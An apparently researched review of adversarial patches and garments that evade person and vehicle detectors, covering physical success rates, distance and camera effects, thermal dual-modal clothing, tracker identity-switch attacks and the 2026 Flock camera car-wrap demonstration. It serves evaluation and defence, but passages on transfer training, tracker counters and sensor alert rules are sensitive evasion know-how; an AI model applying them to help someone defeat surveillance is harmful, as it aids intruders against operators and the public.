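| random noise | 7.3% |

At this size the natural-looking patches did no better than noise. All the rates are low partly because the test used a confidence threshold of 0.001, so even a box with very low confidence counted as a detection. The comparison is also unfair to the repeating texture, which was designed to cover the whole body. Another team made clothes from a variant of that texture from the same 2022 paper and photographed people wearing them at 3.5 to 41 metres. YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 37% of the front and back views and about 46% of the side views, but almost never missed people in normal clothes.

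Clothing also changes shape as the wearer moves. An arm across the chest, a turn of the hips or a fold changes the pattern in ways that rotating and scaling a flat picture cannot reproduce. *VFACamou* (2026) states that most physical attacks generalise poorly to people because they were designed for rigid objects. According to *UV-Attack* (2025), many earlier attempts avoided the problem by putting the patch on the front of a T-shirt, which leaves the back and sides uncovered.

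Guesmi and colleagues added simulated creases to the training and reached an 82% success rate against YOLOv7 on digital images. In physical tests on smart cameras, which run the detector on the device, they reached 65%. The cameras ran a different and much smaller detector, YOLOv3-tiny, so the 17-point difference does not measure the effect of printing and wearing the patch.

### What realistic rendering does to a success rate

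Staging thousands of photographs with printed patches is too expensive for most groups, so they paste patches into pictures instead. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, measured how misleading this can be. Their benchmark has 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how a patch would look on it. They used the sign's corners or edges to find the perspective, and its pixel values to find a contrast factor α and a brightness shift β, which turn the patch P into αP + β. To check the rendering, they photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs of pictures.

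They then ran white-box hiding and relabelling attacks on three detectors, using one patch for each type of sign. Each table cell shows the success rate on a simple synthetic test, with an artificial sign pasted on a background, followed by the rate on the realistic pictures.

| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 cm | 73% → 39% | 89% → 39% | 57% → 28% |
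| 25 × 50 cm | 88% → 56% | 91% → 53% | 73% → 38% |
| two of 25 × 50 cm | 100% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 96% → 84% |

The synthetic test overestimated every attack and ranked the sign types in the wrong order of vulnerability. Lighting affected the results more than perspective did. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, because a patch pasted at full brightness is a much stronger signal than a printed one in the shade.

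Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images and may be a smaller threat than people believed. Their results support this for the smallest patch, but the largest hid or relabelled more than four signs in five, even under realistic rendering. They argue that stickers of that size would draw attention, which is a fair point about road signs but a weaker one about people, because a loud print covering a shirt draws little attention.

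REAP contains signs but no people. Signs are flat and stiff, which makes them easy surfaces for an attacker, so a patch on clothing could well lose more of its effectiveness between the laboratory and the street than a patch on a sign does.

### The same patch through six cameras

A camera sends the detector a heavily processed picture. Its lens blurs the scene slightly, and its image signal processor removes noise, corrects colours and adjusts contrast, with settings that differ between manufacturers. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) presents perturbations that target one camera's lens or processor. They fool that camera's classifier more than 90% of the time but leave other cameras with the same classifier unaffected.

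Wei and colleagues tested this with people. One participant carried a patch while two cameras and four phones photographed the same scenes, 20 images per device for each patch, with YOLOv5 as the detector:

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2019 patch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| the team's patch, without camera simulation | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
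| the team's full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

With 20 images, each image accounts for 5 percentage points. A difference between 10% and 20% could easily be chance, but a difference between 35% on one camera and 0% on another probably isn't.

The last row suggests that differences between cameras are not reliable protection against these patches. The team trained a network to imitate a camera's processor, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. Training then alternated between changing the patch to hide the person better and changing the camera settings to make the patch fail. The resulting patch worked on all six devices.

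In Wei and colleagues' digital tests, the 2019 patch hid 19.7% of the people in unprocessed pictures and between 23% and 38% under four simulated camera processor settings. Nearly all the other patterns improved with processing too. These results contradict the paper's claim that camera processing inherently weakens attacks. Processing makes the outcome less predictable, which sometimes helps the attacker.

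JPEG compression also did little to weaken the printed patches. In the physical tests, the full method's success rate fell from 95.8% to 93.3% after compression, while the rate for the version without camera simulation rose from 70% to 90.8%. JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, which would destroy a perturbation made of faint speckle, but it keeps the coarse structure that gives a broad, strongly coloured pattern most of its effect. Surveillance video is often compressed much more heavily than a photograph, and these tests did not cover that.

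### Distance

A patch needs pixels, and they run out quickly. Suppose a full-HD camera has a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees and the software shrinks each frame to a width of 640 pixels. A patch 40 centimetres wide then covers this much of the picture:

| Distance | Width in the original frame | Width the detector receives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 128 pixels | 43 pixels |
| 10 m | 38 pixels | 13 pixels |
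| 20 m | 19 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 40 m | 10 pixels | 3 pixels |

At 20 metres the detector gets a six-by-six grid of colours in place of the pattern. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, found that most attacks handle this badly, because researchers simulate distance by simply shrinking the patch. In reality three more things happen. Air scatters light, so the object's colour I fades towards the colour of the sky S with distance d:

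I(d) = I · e^(−βd) + S · (1 − e^(−βd))

Here β grows with haze. The camera also blurs the scene before sampling it, which affects small, distant objects most. Its software then sharpens the image and changes the contrast. The team built a simulator of these effects with only 15 adjustable parameters and fitted it to photographs of printed images taken from up to 40 metres away.

Better simulation showed a conflict between hiding a person at short range and at long range. Close up, the detector receives both the coarse shapes and the fine texture of the patch, but far away it receives only the coarse shapes. The coarse shapes that work best at 4 metres differ from those that work at 40. Cheng and colleagues used the coarse shapes for long distances and the fine texture for short ones.

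Cheng and colleagues tested printed patches of 72 by 50 centimetres, more than twice the area of the 2019 patch, at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. Averaged over those distances, the T-shirt method of 2020 hid the person from YOLOv5 in 22% of images. The standard remedy, stronger random variation of colour and noise during training, lowered that to 8% to 10%. One of the natural-looking methods reached 19%. Their own method reached 65% with the distance simulator alone and 74% once the coarse and fine structure served separate functions. On two other phones it reached 68% and 72%.

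Older patches worked poorly at long range largely because of how researchers had trained them, so their weakness doesn't show that detectors are safe at that range. The benefit to an attacker ends at about 41 metres, because beyond that distance the detectors failed to find people reliably even without a patch.

### Old patches, current detectors

A printed pattern designed to fool an older detector may still work on a new one. The method used to make the pattern may also still work when someone runs it again on the new detector. Studies often report on the method, and readers can mistake this for evidence that the original pattern still works.

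*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* compares six attacks on detectors up to YOLOv9. It seems to use a new patch for each attack and detector, because the scores for its own attack, TriPatch, match those it reports for patches trained and tested on the same detector. The 2019 method is still effective by this measure. With the detector's output on clean pictures set at 100, the 2019 patches cut average precision to 16 on both YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and to 39 on Faster R-CNN. TriPatch, which is also designed to displace the boxes and make them eliminate one another in non-maximum suppression, cut it to 7 on both YOLO versions and to 28 on Faster R-CNN.

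These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The same 2019 method reduced YOLOv5's average precision to 13 in this study and 68 in Wei and colleagues' comparison, although both used INRIA pictures. Patch size, how the detector was trained and what counts as a correct answer can differ between such tests. Average precision can also fall for reasons that don't help an intruder. One patch in Wei and colleagues' study cut it from 85 to 21, mostly by making the detector draw extra boxes. In their physical tests, the same patch hid the person in one of 120 photographs.

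Cheng and colleagues have the most useful results on how well a fixed pattern transfers between detectors. They photographed people with printed patches and ran the pictures through seven detectors, four of which are in the table. The last column shows results for a patch trained jointly on two versions of the detector Mask R-CNN, neither of which is in the table.

| Detector | Random pattern | Patch trained on YOLOv5 | Patch trained on two other detectors |
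|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 4% | 49% | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9% | 26% | 77% |
| Deformable DETR (transformer) | 6% | 63% | 75% |
| RetinaNet with a transformer backbone | 19% | 34% | 87% |

A patch trained on one detector lost at least a third of its 74% success rate on three of these four detectors. Training on two detectors removed most of that loss, including on models not used in training. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the exact model an operator uses.

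Transformers do not offer dependable protection either. Deformable DETR was the easiest of the four to fool with the YOLOv5 patch. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* was less effective against YOLOS, another transformer, suppressing 59.1% of the objects, compared with 77.5% on YOLOv5 and 89.7% on Faster R-CNN. But that attack builds its patches by querying each detector for scores, so its results provide little evidence about transfer.

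*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) includes a newer model, YOLOv11, and patches not optimised for detectors. Alone, these patches lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision only from 36.9 to 33.6. Combined with image noise, they lowered it to 20.9 and lowered YOLOv11's from 45.7 to 25.5. The study reports no result for noise without a patch, so the noise may have caused most of the drop in the combined tests.

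### Reading a success rate for one fixed camera

An average rate across other people's equipment can be badly wrong for a fixed camera, which has one lens, one processor, one detector and one viewing angle. The 2019 patch averaged 17.5% across Wei and colleagues' six devices, but its rate was 0% on one and 35% on another.

Mounting height also matters. TriPatch's physical tests went no further than 1.5 metres from the camera. A camera mounted 3 metres up is already about 1.7 metres from the chest of someone standing directly below it, and sees that chest at a very steep angle. *AdvSerial* (2026) used more realistic heights of 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors.

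But its scoring rule can also record a successful attack when the guard still gets an alert marked "person". The rule counts a detection as failed if the label is wrong, the confidence is 0.5 or less, or the box overlaps the person too loosely, and a loose box still produces the alert. Cheng and colleagues mention a related effect. Some of their patterns contain vaguely human shapes, and the detector may draw a small "person" box around one of these while missing the wearer. Wei and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the attack fails if the detector finds the person at all, even if the box covers only half the body.

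The area an alert rule covers can matter more than a patch's average success rate. Suppose a patch works in 95% of frames within 8 metres of the camera and in 30% of frames further away. Someone wearing it walks towards the camera from 20 metres to 5, which takes about 11 seconds, or 268 frames. The patch works in 43% of frames on average, but the detector finds the walker in about 150 frames before they come within 8 metres. If the alert rule covers the whole path, the walker will almost certainly be noticed. If it covers only the last 3 metres, in front of a door, the relevant success rate is 95%.

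A detector's baseline confidence without a patch also varies within a scene. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) reports that it depends on the person's position and the lighting, and that a fixed scene can have spots where detection is weak.

Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange the possible tests in five stages: digital images, short-range laboratory trials, changes of distance and camera, success over many frames with a tracker running, and systems that add thermal cameras. Most papers cover only the early stages. A high per-frame success rate in those stages shows that the detector can be fooled, but a low rate is weak evidence that it is safe, because an attacker can train a better patch. To learn whether an intruder would get past a particular camera, an operator has to record people walking through the scene with and without a test patch, at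 different distances and times of day, and check how long each gap in detection lasts and whether the alert still fires.

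## Clothing tested against thermal cameras and tracking software

Most of the patches described so far were tested against one ordinary camera, with each frame scored separately. Researchers have also attacked two further checks that many operators use, thermal cameras and tracking software. Thermal cameras can register body heat in the dark, and Dela Cruz and colleagues note that night-time monitoring and perimeter security often rely on them, alone or paired with visible-light cameras. A patterned shirt might therefore fail in the storage yard after dark. Tracking software uses a person's position in earlier frames, so it might still follow them when the detector misses a few frames.

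### One garment, two kinds of physics

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so a printed pattern works through its colours. A thermal camera records infrared radiation that the surface gives off, which depends mainly on its temperature. Two inks on the same shirt have almost the same temperature, so a colourful print may look like plain cloth in a thermal image. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes how an attack on a visible-light detector may cause disturbances that an infrared sensor hardly registers.

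To hide from both cameras, the attacker has to push two confidence scores below the detection threshold τ with one object. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) sets this goal for pedestrians:

f_vis(x′_vis) < τ and f_inf(x′_inf) < τ

Here x′_vis and x′_inf are the visible and infrared pictures of the person wearing the patch, and f_vis and f_inf are the two detectors' scores. The patch's colour mainly affects f_vis and its temperature mainly affects f_inf, but its outline appears in both pictures. The 2023 method therefore uses a single material that looks different to each sensor, and optimises the patch's outline.

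### The heated shirt

In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (November 2025), the Chinese team of Long, Jiang and colleagues describes a garment that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until the wearer switches on its heating elements. The heat reveals a hidden colour pattern and creates a shape in the thermal image. The full change takes about 50 seconds. Earlier patches were always visible, which made their wearers conspicuous to people.

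The stated objective is to find one patch p that lowers detection confidence in pairs of matching pictures, Iᵛ (visible) and Iʳ (infrared):

minimise over p: L_adv( T(Iᵛ, Iʳ with p on each person) )

T stands for the visible and infrared detectors, and L_adv is small when they miss people. In practice, the team optimised the outline and the colours separately. It first pasted different outlines onto the people in infrared pictures and kept those that hid the most people. It then fixed the outline and optimised the colours against a visible-light detector, over many simulated views.

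The digital tests measured the drop in detections as a share of the detections on clean pictures, at a threshold of 0.5. The table compares the new patch with the 2019 patch in visible light and with an earlier infrared patch in thermal pictures.

| Detector | Visible: new patch | Visible: 2019 patch | Infrared: new patch | Infrared: earlier patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 34.6% | 85.4% | 72.7% |
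| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 31.4% | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 29.7% | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| DETR (transformer) | 38.4% | 25.2% | 80.2% | 65.8% |

The thermal detectors were easier to fool than the visible-light ones, though the choice of test images may exaggerate the difference. The visible-light images came from INRIA, the dataset the team had used to fine-tune the visible-light detectors. The thermal images came from LLVIP, which the team had used in training the patch but not in fine-tuning the thermal detectors. The thermal detectors may have been weaker because the images were unfamiliar.

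For the physical tests, the team made T-shirts from the ten best patches and filmed people in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. In the published frames, the detectors miss the wearer and find the people nearby. In one example, detection confidence fell from 0.84 in infrared and 0.85 in visible light to below 0.4 in both. In the abstract, the team claims a success rate above 80% in real surroundings, but the paper has no table of physical trials, so it's unclear how many people or frames the figure covers.

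The evidence on distance also consists of example frames. Long and colleagues report that both detectors missed the wearer at up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the pattern was too small and blurred to fool the visible-light detector, but the infrared detector still missed the wearer. They also report that the shirt worked at viewing angles of up to 35 degrees, but they give no success rate for any distance or angle. The 30-metre limit must depend heavily on the lens. With the wide-angle camera from the earlier distance example, a patch half a metre wide would cover only about five pixels of the detector's input at that range.

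### What a second sensor adds

Separate success rates for two sensors don't show how often both miss the same person. The result also depends on how the system combines them. Suppose the YOLOv3 rates, 54.4% and 85.4%, applied to the same group of people, all of whom both cameras would normally detect:

| Alert rule | Missed, if the sensors fail independently | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| either camera detects a person | 46% | 40–54% |
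| both cameras detect a person | 93% | 85–100% |

An operator troubled by false alarms might require both cameras to detect a person before raising an alert, but this makes hiding easier than it would be with either camera alone, because the attacker only has to fool one of them. If a detection by either camera is enough to raise an alert, the attacker has to fool both. That is hard with an ordinary printed patch, but much easier with a garment designed for both sensors.

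Some systems instead feed the visible and infrared pictures into one detector that combines them. The digital tests scored the two kinds of picture separately, so their rates don't show how a combined detector would perform.

A monitoring system could also treat disagreement between the cameras as a warning. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest this, but neither their paper nor the clothing study reports a test of it. There is some reason to try it, because beyond 30 metres only the visible-light detector found the shirt's wearer. At closer range both detectors missed the wearer, so the check would not have raised a warning. Cameras also disagree without any attack. A person in an unlit corner may appear only in the thermal picture, and a person in front of a sun-warmed wall only in the visible one. An operator would need to know how often this happens before using disagreement as an alarm.

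### How a tracker confirms, keeps and drops a path

For each path, most trackers store the position and size of the latest box and how fast each is changing. They use these to predict the next box, usually assuming that the person keeps moving at the same velocity. They then compare the predictions with the new detections, often by overlap (the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together), and pair them so that the total score is best. Some trackers also compare embeddings of people's appearance.

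Two counters control when a tracker starts and deletes an object's path. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common setting, in which the tracker starts a path after detecting an object continuously for 0.2 seconds and deletes the path after 2 seconds without a match. At 30 frames a second, these limits are 6 and 60 frames. The first counter filters out brief false detections, and the second keeps the path when the detector briefly misses the object.

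To erase an object that the software is already tracking, an attacker has to hide it for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues concluded from a study of driving videos that this takes a success rate of more than 98% per frame, which no attack on detectors had reached at the time. Even at 98%, the chance of hiding the object in all 60 frames would be only about 30% (0.98⁶⁰) if frames were independent.

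This requirement applies to someone the tracker is already following, such as a person who switches on a heated shirt in view of the camera. Someone who arrives with the pattern visible only has to avoid six consecutive detections.

### Staying unseen for thirty frames

Suppose a detector misses the wearer of a patterned shirt in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of a miss in all 30 frames of one second would be

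0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042, or about 4%.

This figure applies if a single detection triggers an alert. If the alert needs a confirmed path, the wearer is far more likely to avoid it. With a detection rate of 10%, the probability of six detections in a row somewhere in those 30 frames is about 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector missed only half the frames, the wearer would avoid a confirmed path about 81% of the time. A tracker can keep following a known person through brief misses, but a new arrival can more easily go unnoticed because brief detections aren't enough to confirm a path.

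Real misses cluster, however, because a person walking at 1.1 metres a second moves less than 4 centimetres between frames. To see how much this matters, suppose misses and detections come in blocks, with the same result in every frame of a block and an average miss rate of 90%:

| Length of each block | Chance of 30 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 4% |
| 5 frames | 53% |
| 10 frames | 73% |
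| 30 frames | 90% |

Clustering also makes it easier for the tracker to confirm a path, because detections cluster as well as misses. If both come in blocks of ten frames, one block of detections is enough to start a path, and the chance of at least one such block is 27%. The same average miss rate can therefore help or hurt the wearer, depending on the alert rule and how the misses cluster.

Physical tests suggest that the blocks of missed frames can be long. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patches against trackers and found that each worked only within a limited range of distances. One was effective between 1.2 and 4.1 metres from the camera. Someone walking straight towards the camera at 1.1 metres a second would spend about 79 frames in that range. But neither this study nor the one on heated clothing reports the length of these blocks, so the lengths in the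 table are illustrations rather than measurements.

### Taking over another path

An attacker can also leave people visible and corrupt the tracker's record of which person is which. Jia and colleagues did this by erasing an object's real box and inserting a false one slightly to the side. The tracker takes the false box as the object's new position and calculates a false velocity from it. Its predictions then drift away from the object, so the real box no longer matches them when it returns. On 20 driving clips, this worked nearly every time if the attack fooled the detector in three consecutive frames. Erasing the real box for three frames without inserting a false one worked at most 25% of the time.

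With the usual settings, the drifting path can last for two seconds, while the real object gets a new path after 0.2 seconds. That short gap could be dangerous for a car, but a security guard would probably care more about the change of identity. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) targeted pedestrians' identities directly in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*. Their attack, digital like the first, succeeded more than 95% of the time and altered only four frames on average.

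*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person can make a tracker swap two identities by the way they move, without a patch or access to the video. The attacker walks close to another person and changes speed abruptly, so that the tracker's prediction for the attacker lands on the other person. Suppose the attacker's box overlaps the prediction for the attacker by 0.12, and the bystander's box overlaps the prediction for the bystander by 0.80, for a total of 0.92. If the boxes overlap each other's predictions by 0.50 and 0.49, that total is 0.99, and the tracker swaps the identities because it chooses the pairing with the larger total.

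The researchers first simulated an attacker who used a model of SORT, the simplest tracker, to calculate every step. They replayed the same movements on five other trackers. They then filmed real people on a terrace from a rooftop, with the attacker following simple rules of thumb. The figures in brackets show how often identities were wrong when two people crossed paths without an attack.

| Tracker | Uses appearance | Simulation | Terrace, similar clothes | Terrace, different clothes |
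|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | no | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | no | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | no | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | yes | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | yes | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | yes | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The simulation favoured the attacker because it used perfect detections and two people who looked identical. The terrace results are more relevant to an ordinary camera, but the researchers defined success more loosely there. An attack on the terrace succeeded if one person's identity passed to the other, whereas the simulation required the two people to exchange identities.

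Comparing appearance helped some trackers but did not reliably protect them. StrongSORT resisted every attempt on the terrace but failed in 84% of simulated attacks, so its terrace result may be due as much to the limits of a human attacker as to the tracker. In the team's real-world trials, DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies mainly on appearance, confused identities in 22.5% to 30% of crossings without any attack, even when the two people wore different clothes.

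These attacks don't hide anyone, so a rule that alerts on any person in the yard would still work. But a guard who follows a suspect's tracking number may end up following a bystander. The attacks could also defeat the yard's two-second rule. If the system times each path separately, an intruder whose number changes every second never reaches two seconds.

### False boxes and damaged memory

The patches in *PapMOT* disrupt tracking by creating false boxes that overlap the real person. Long and colleagues trained them with one loss term that lowers the person's detection score, another that smooths the pattern, and a third that pulls the false box towards the real one. The tracker may then attach the person's identity to the false box.

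They measured the damage in two ways. The tracking attack success rate is the average fall in two standard tracking scores, divided by the share of boxes under attack. The identity obfuscation rate is the number of identity switches divided by the maximum the authors consider possible in the video. On the pedestrian videos of MOT17, with ByteTrack as the tracker and half the boxes under attack, the results were:

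| Attack | Tracking attack success rate | Identity obfuscation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 hiding patch | 61.4 | 7.4 |
| *PapMOT* without the term that aligns the boxes | 61.3 | 7.2 |
| full *PapMOT* patch | 94.6 | 79.5 |
| digital attack by Lin and colleagues | 21.0 | 42.3 |

A score of 94.6 here means the tracking scores fell by an average of about 47 points, because only half the boxes were attacked. Judging by the obfuscation rates, a patch made for hiding rarely switches identities, while one designed to place overlapping boxes often does. *PapMOT* also used MOT17 videos to train its patches. On the more crowded MOT20 videos, the two scores were lower, at 58.5 and 53.9.

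The physical evidence is more limited. The team printed the patches on boards and showed identity switches in several filmed scenes, one within 30 frames. Plain white, plain black and photographic boards of the same size caused no switches, so covering part of the body did not explain the effect. The paper reports working ranges for the printed patches but no success rate.

Digital attacks that add false boxes can disrupt tracking across a whole scene. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, altered every frame of simulated driving video and attacked only the detector. They scored the results with HOTA, which combines detection accuracy (DetA) and the consistency of identities (AssA):

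HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

With YOLOv3 as the detector, HOTA fell from 53–56 to 15–17 across four trackers. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27. Another score, MOTA, is 1 minus the number of misses, false boxes and identity switches per real object. Its worst value was −772.6%, or nearly nine errors for each real object. These results are consistent with the 98% requirement that Jia and colleagues found, because that requirement concerns erasing an object, while false boxes caused most of the tracking failure here. A single perturbation reused for every frame was less effective. Many of its false boxes had labels such as "bird" or "chair", which a system that tracks only vehicles would discard.

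Some newer trackers replace the separate prediction step with a learned memory that passes from frame to frame. This memory can dampen a brief disturbance, but it can also carry an error forward. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on this memory in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*. One fills the tracker's limited slots with false paths, and the other makes its record of each person differ from the record in the previous frame. On MOT20, the second attack cut the HOTA of the tracker MeMOTR from 69.6 to 37.7 and increased identity switches more than tenfold. In an example from MOT17, an attack on one frame made MeMOTR lose every path, and it took about 15 frames to start tracking people again.

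Those were white-box attacks on stored video, and each frame took about three seconds to compute. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated two kinds of interference with the camera itself, blur from sound waves and coloured stripes from electromagnetic signals. The simulated interference lowered HOTA by 5 to 19 points, but the team didn't carry out these attacks on a real camera.

Wang and colleagues suggest using several cameras or a laser scanner to measure depth, so that a tracker can separate people who overlap in the picture. They also suggest motion models that allow for sudden changes of speed. They tested neither as a defence, and they warn that tuning a tracker for unusual movement could make it confuse identities more often when nobody is attacking it.

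## The wrapped car and the camouflage shirt of 2026

Two attempts to hide from cameras drew wide press coverage in the late summer of 2026. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, drove a car covered in a computer-generated pattern past a licence-plate camera at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The artist Simon Weckert made a shirt that stopped a camera's software from labelling the person behind it. Both are hiding attacks, like the printed patches that researchers have tested since 2019. Those researchers counted successes over hundreds of images. The public demonstrations lasted only a few moments each, so they support much weaker claims than those in the headlines.

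### What a Flock camera detects

The camera at Def Con came from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company with more than 80,000 cameras across the US, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. Police can search its records by plate number, but also by a car's make, body style, roof rack or bumper stickers.

Outsiders learned more about the software in September 2026, when hackers took down a Flock camera, copied its storage and gave the files to journalists. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software, Revealing How the Company Tracks Cars*, reports that programs on the camera detect vehicles, people, plates and bicycles. When something moves into view, the camera takes about 28 to 100 photographs, crops out the relevant parts and sends them to Flock's servers, according to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026). The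 servers read the plate and identify the make and model. The theft may allow white-box attacks on the camera's detector, if the readable files include its parameters, but not on the plate-reading software, which runs on the servers.

Swearingen's wrap targets the detection step. If the camera misses the car, it should have nothing to send. But the software also looks for plates, so it might still crop the plate of a car it failed to recognise.

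### The drive-past

Swearingen wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris with help from Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars. He said the wheels had been a challenge. The car passed the camera on 7 August, and the security company Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded it but its detection software logged nothing. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes Swearingen as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective."

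Donut Media's video appeared in September, and Carscoops (2026) describes a less impressive result. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well.

According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence that it has found a car is at least 75%. That would make the attacker's job fairly easy. In the weighted-sum model, a confidence c corresponds to a sum of ln(c / (1 − c)), so lowering the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75 means reducing the sum by 1.1. Swearingen's simulated clothing tests use a threshold of 0.25, and in his example a person in an ordinary T-shirt scores 0.89, so the sum has to fall by 3.2. But the 75% figure comes from Swearingen, not Flock, and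 it fits poorly with the stolen software, which takes its photographs when something moves, before determining whether the object is a car.

The video doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pattern. Covering the windows also hides the glass, seats and driver, which might help a detector recognise a car. The team could have checked this by covering the same areas in plain vinyl. Carscoops suggests that Flock's cameras had detected the wrapped body from other details, such as the wheels and the car's heat. Covering the windows should have had little effect on either, so those details can't have been enough on their own.

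A camera can also miss a car because of an ordinary malfunction. The stolen camera's logs covered about 21 days and more than 50,000 vehicles, and they recorded some 27,000 full-disk errors, along with crashes and reboots. The alert logs from Def Con would help rule out such a failure, but they remain unpublished, according to the Italian technology site Assodigitale.

Even if the wrap did cause the miss, one pass says very little about how often it would work. If the wrap succeeds with probability p on each pass, the chance of n successes in n passes is pⁿ. A 95% confidence interval excludes values of p so low that this chance would be under 2.5%, which gives a lower bound of 0.025^(1/n):

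| Passes, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |

An afternoon of driving around the block could therefore have produced fairly strong evidence about that camera under that lighting, if the team had reported every pass.

Flock does not appear to have responded publicly to the wrap. In response to the theft, it said that removing its cameras without authorisation is illegal and that it takes security seriously.

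### Eleven algorithms and 240 trials

The most widely repeated claim about Swearingen's project, noRecognition, is that its patterns defeated eleven detection algorithms. The figures don't establish the conclusion in Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) that the patterns can therefore fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices that run Clearview AI, a face-recognition service.

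Swearingen claims that for each of the eleven models he has found a pattern that beats it. A person wearing a shirt needs one pattern that beats whatever model the camera uses. Swearingen makes this distinction himself in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He calls beating a single model "a solved problem" and says he is still looking for a pattern that works across many.

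The listed models also have little to do with cars. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a radio amateur's summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. Assodigitale reports that the targets on the project's dashboard include Flock plate readers. The two sources may disagree, or the dashboard may name products that use such models. Some of these networks can detect cars as well as people, but a score for failing to detect people doesn't show whether they would miss a Yaris.

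The project's search method resembles those in earlier research. Its software generates a garment pattern, places it on pictures of people in plain clothes, checks whether the detectors still find them and adjusts the pattern. The loss includes terms for objectness, smoothness and printability, as it did for the 2019 patch from KU Leuven. Swearingen says in *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) that the work would have taken about seven years on his home computer but took three months on a more powerful one paid for by a local start-up programme. The dashboard counts 31.7 million tests, which is a measure of how long the software searched. All of those tests were digital, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights.

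The most informative figure comes from simulated tests on a person detector that the project extracted from a real security camera. Garments covering the whole body hid the wearer in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. Assodigitale and hamradio.my both report this figure, but they took it from the project, so they don't independently confirm it. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 55% to 68%.

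That interval assumes 240 independent trials. But the project tests each pattern from several angles and in several poses, and results for the same simulated person are likely to be similar. If the trials consisted of 40 people each seen from six angles, with the same outcome from every angle, there would be only 40 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 46% to 75%.

Choosing the best of many patterns can also inflate the score. If the project compared 1,000 patterns on the same 240 trials, and each had a true success rate of 55%, the best would score about 65% by chance alone. The project tests patterns on people it did not use for optimisation, which prevents one kind of overfitting, but using those same tests to choose the best pattern would reintroduce some of it.

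The project controls well for the effect of covering the body by testing a plain black garment of the same size and subtracting its success rate from the pattern's. If the black garment hides 10% of people and the pattern hides 65%, the project attributes 55 percentage points to the pattern. The 148 misses are a raw count without this subtraction, however, so the pattern itself must account for fewer than 148 unless the black garment hid nobody.

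The project reports a 90% success rate on the public version of YOLOv5. The rate was 28 points lower on the model from the real camera, even though that model appears to belong to the same family and Swearingen had the weights of both. Someone who tested a shirt only on the public model could badly overestimate their chances. Printing and wearing the pattern would probably reduce the success rate further, as realistic rendering did for patches on road signs.

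### The shirt and the screen

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying Weckert's shirt, which has blurry green and pink shapes that resemble flowers. He stood in front of a camera connected to a giant screen, and the software drew a green box around him labeled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he took the shirt away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

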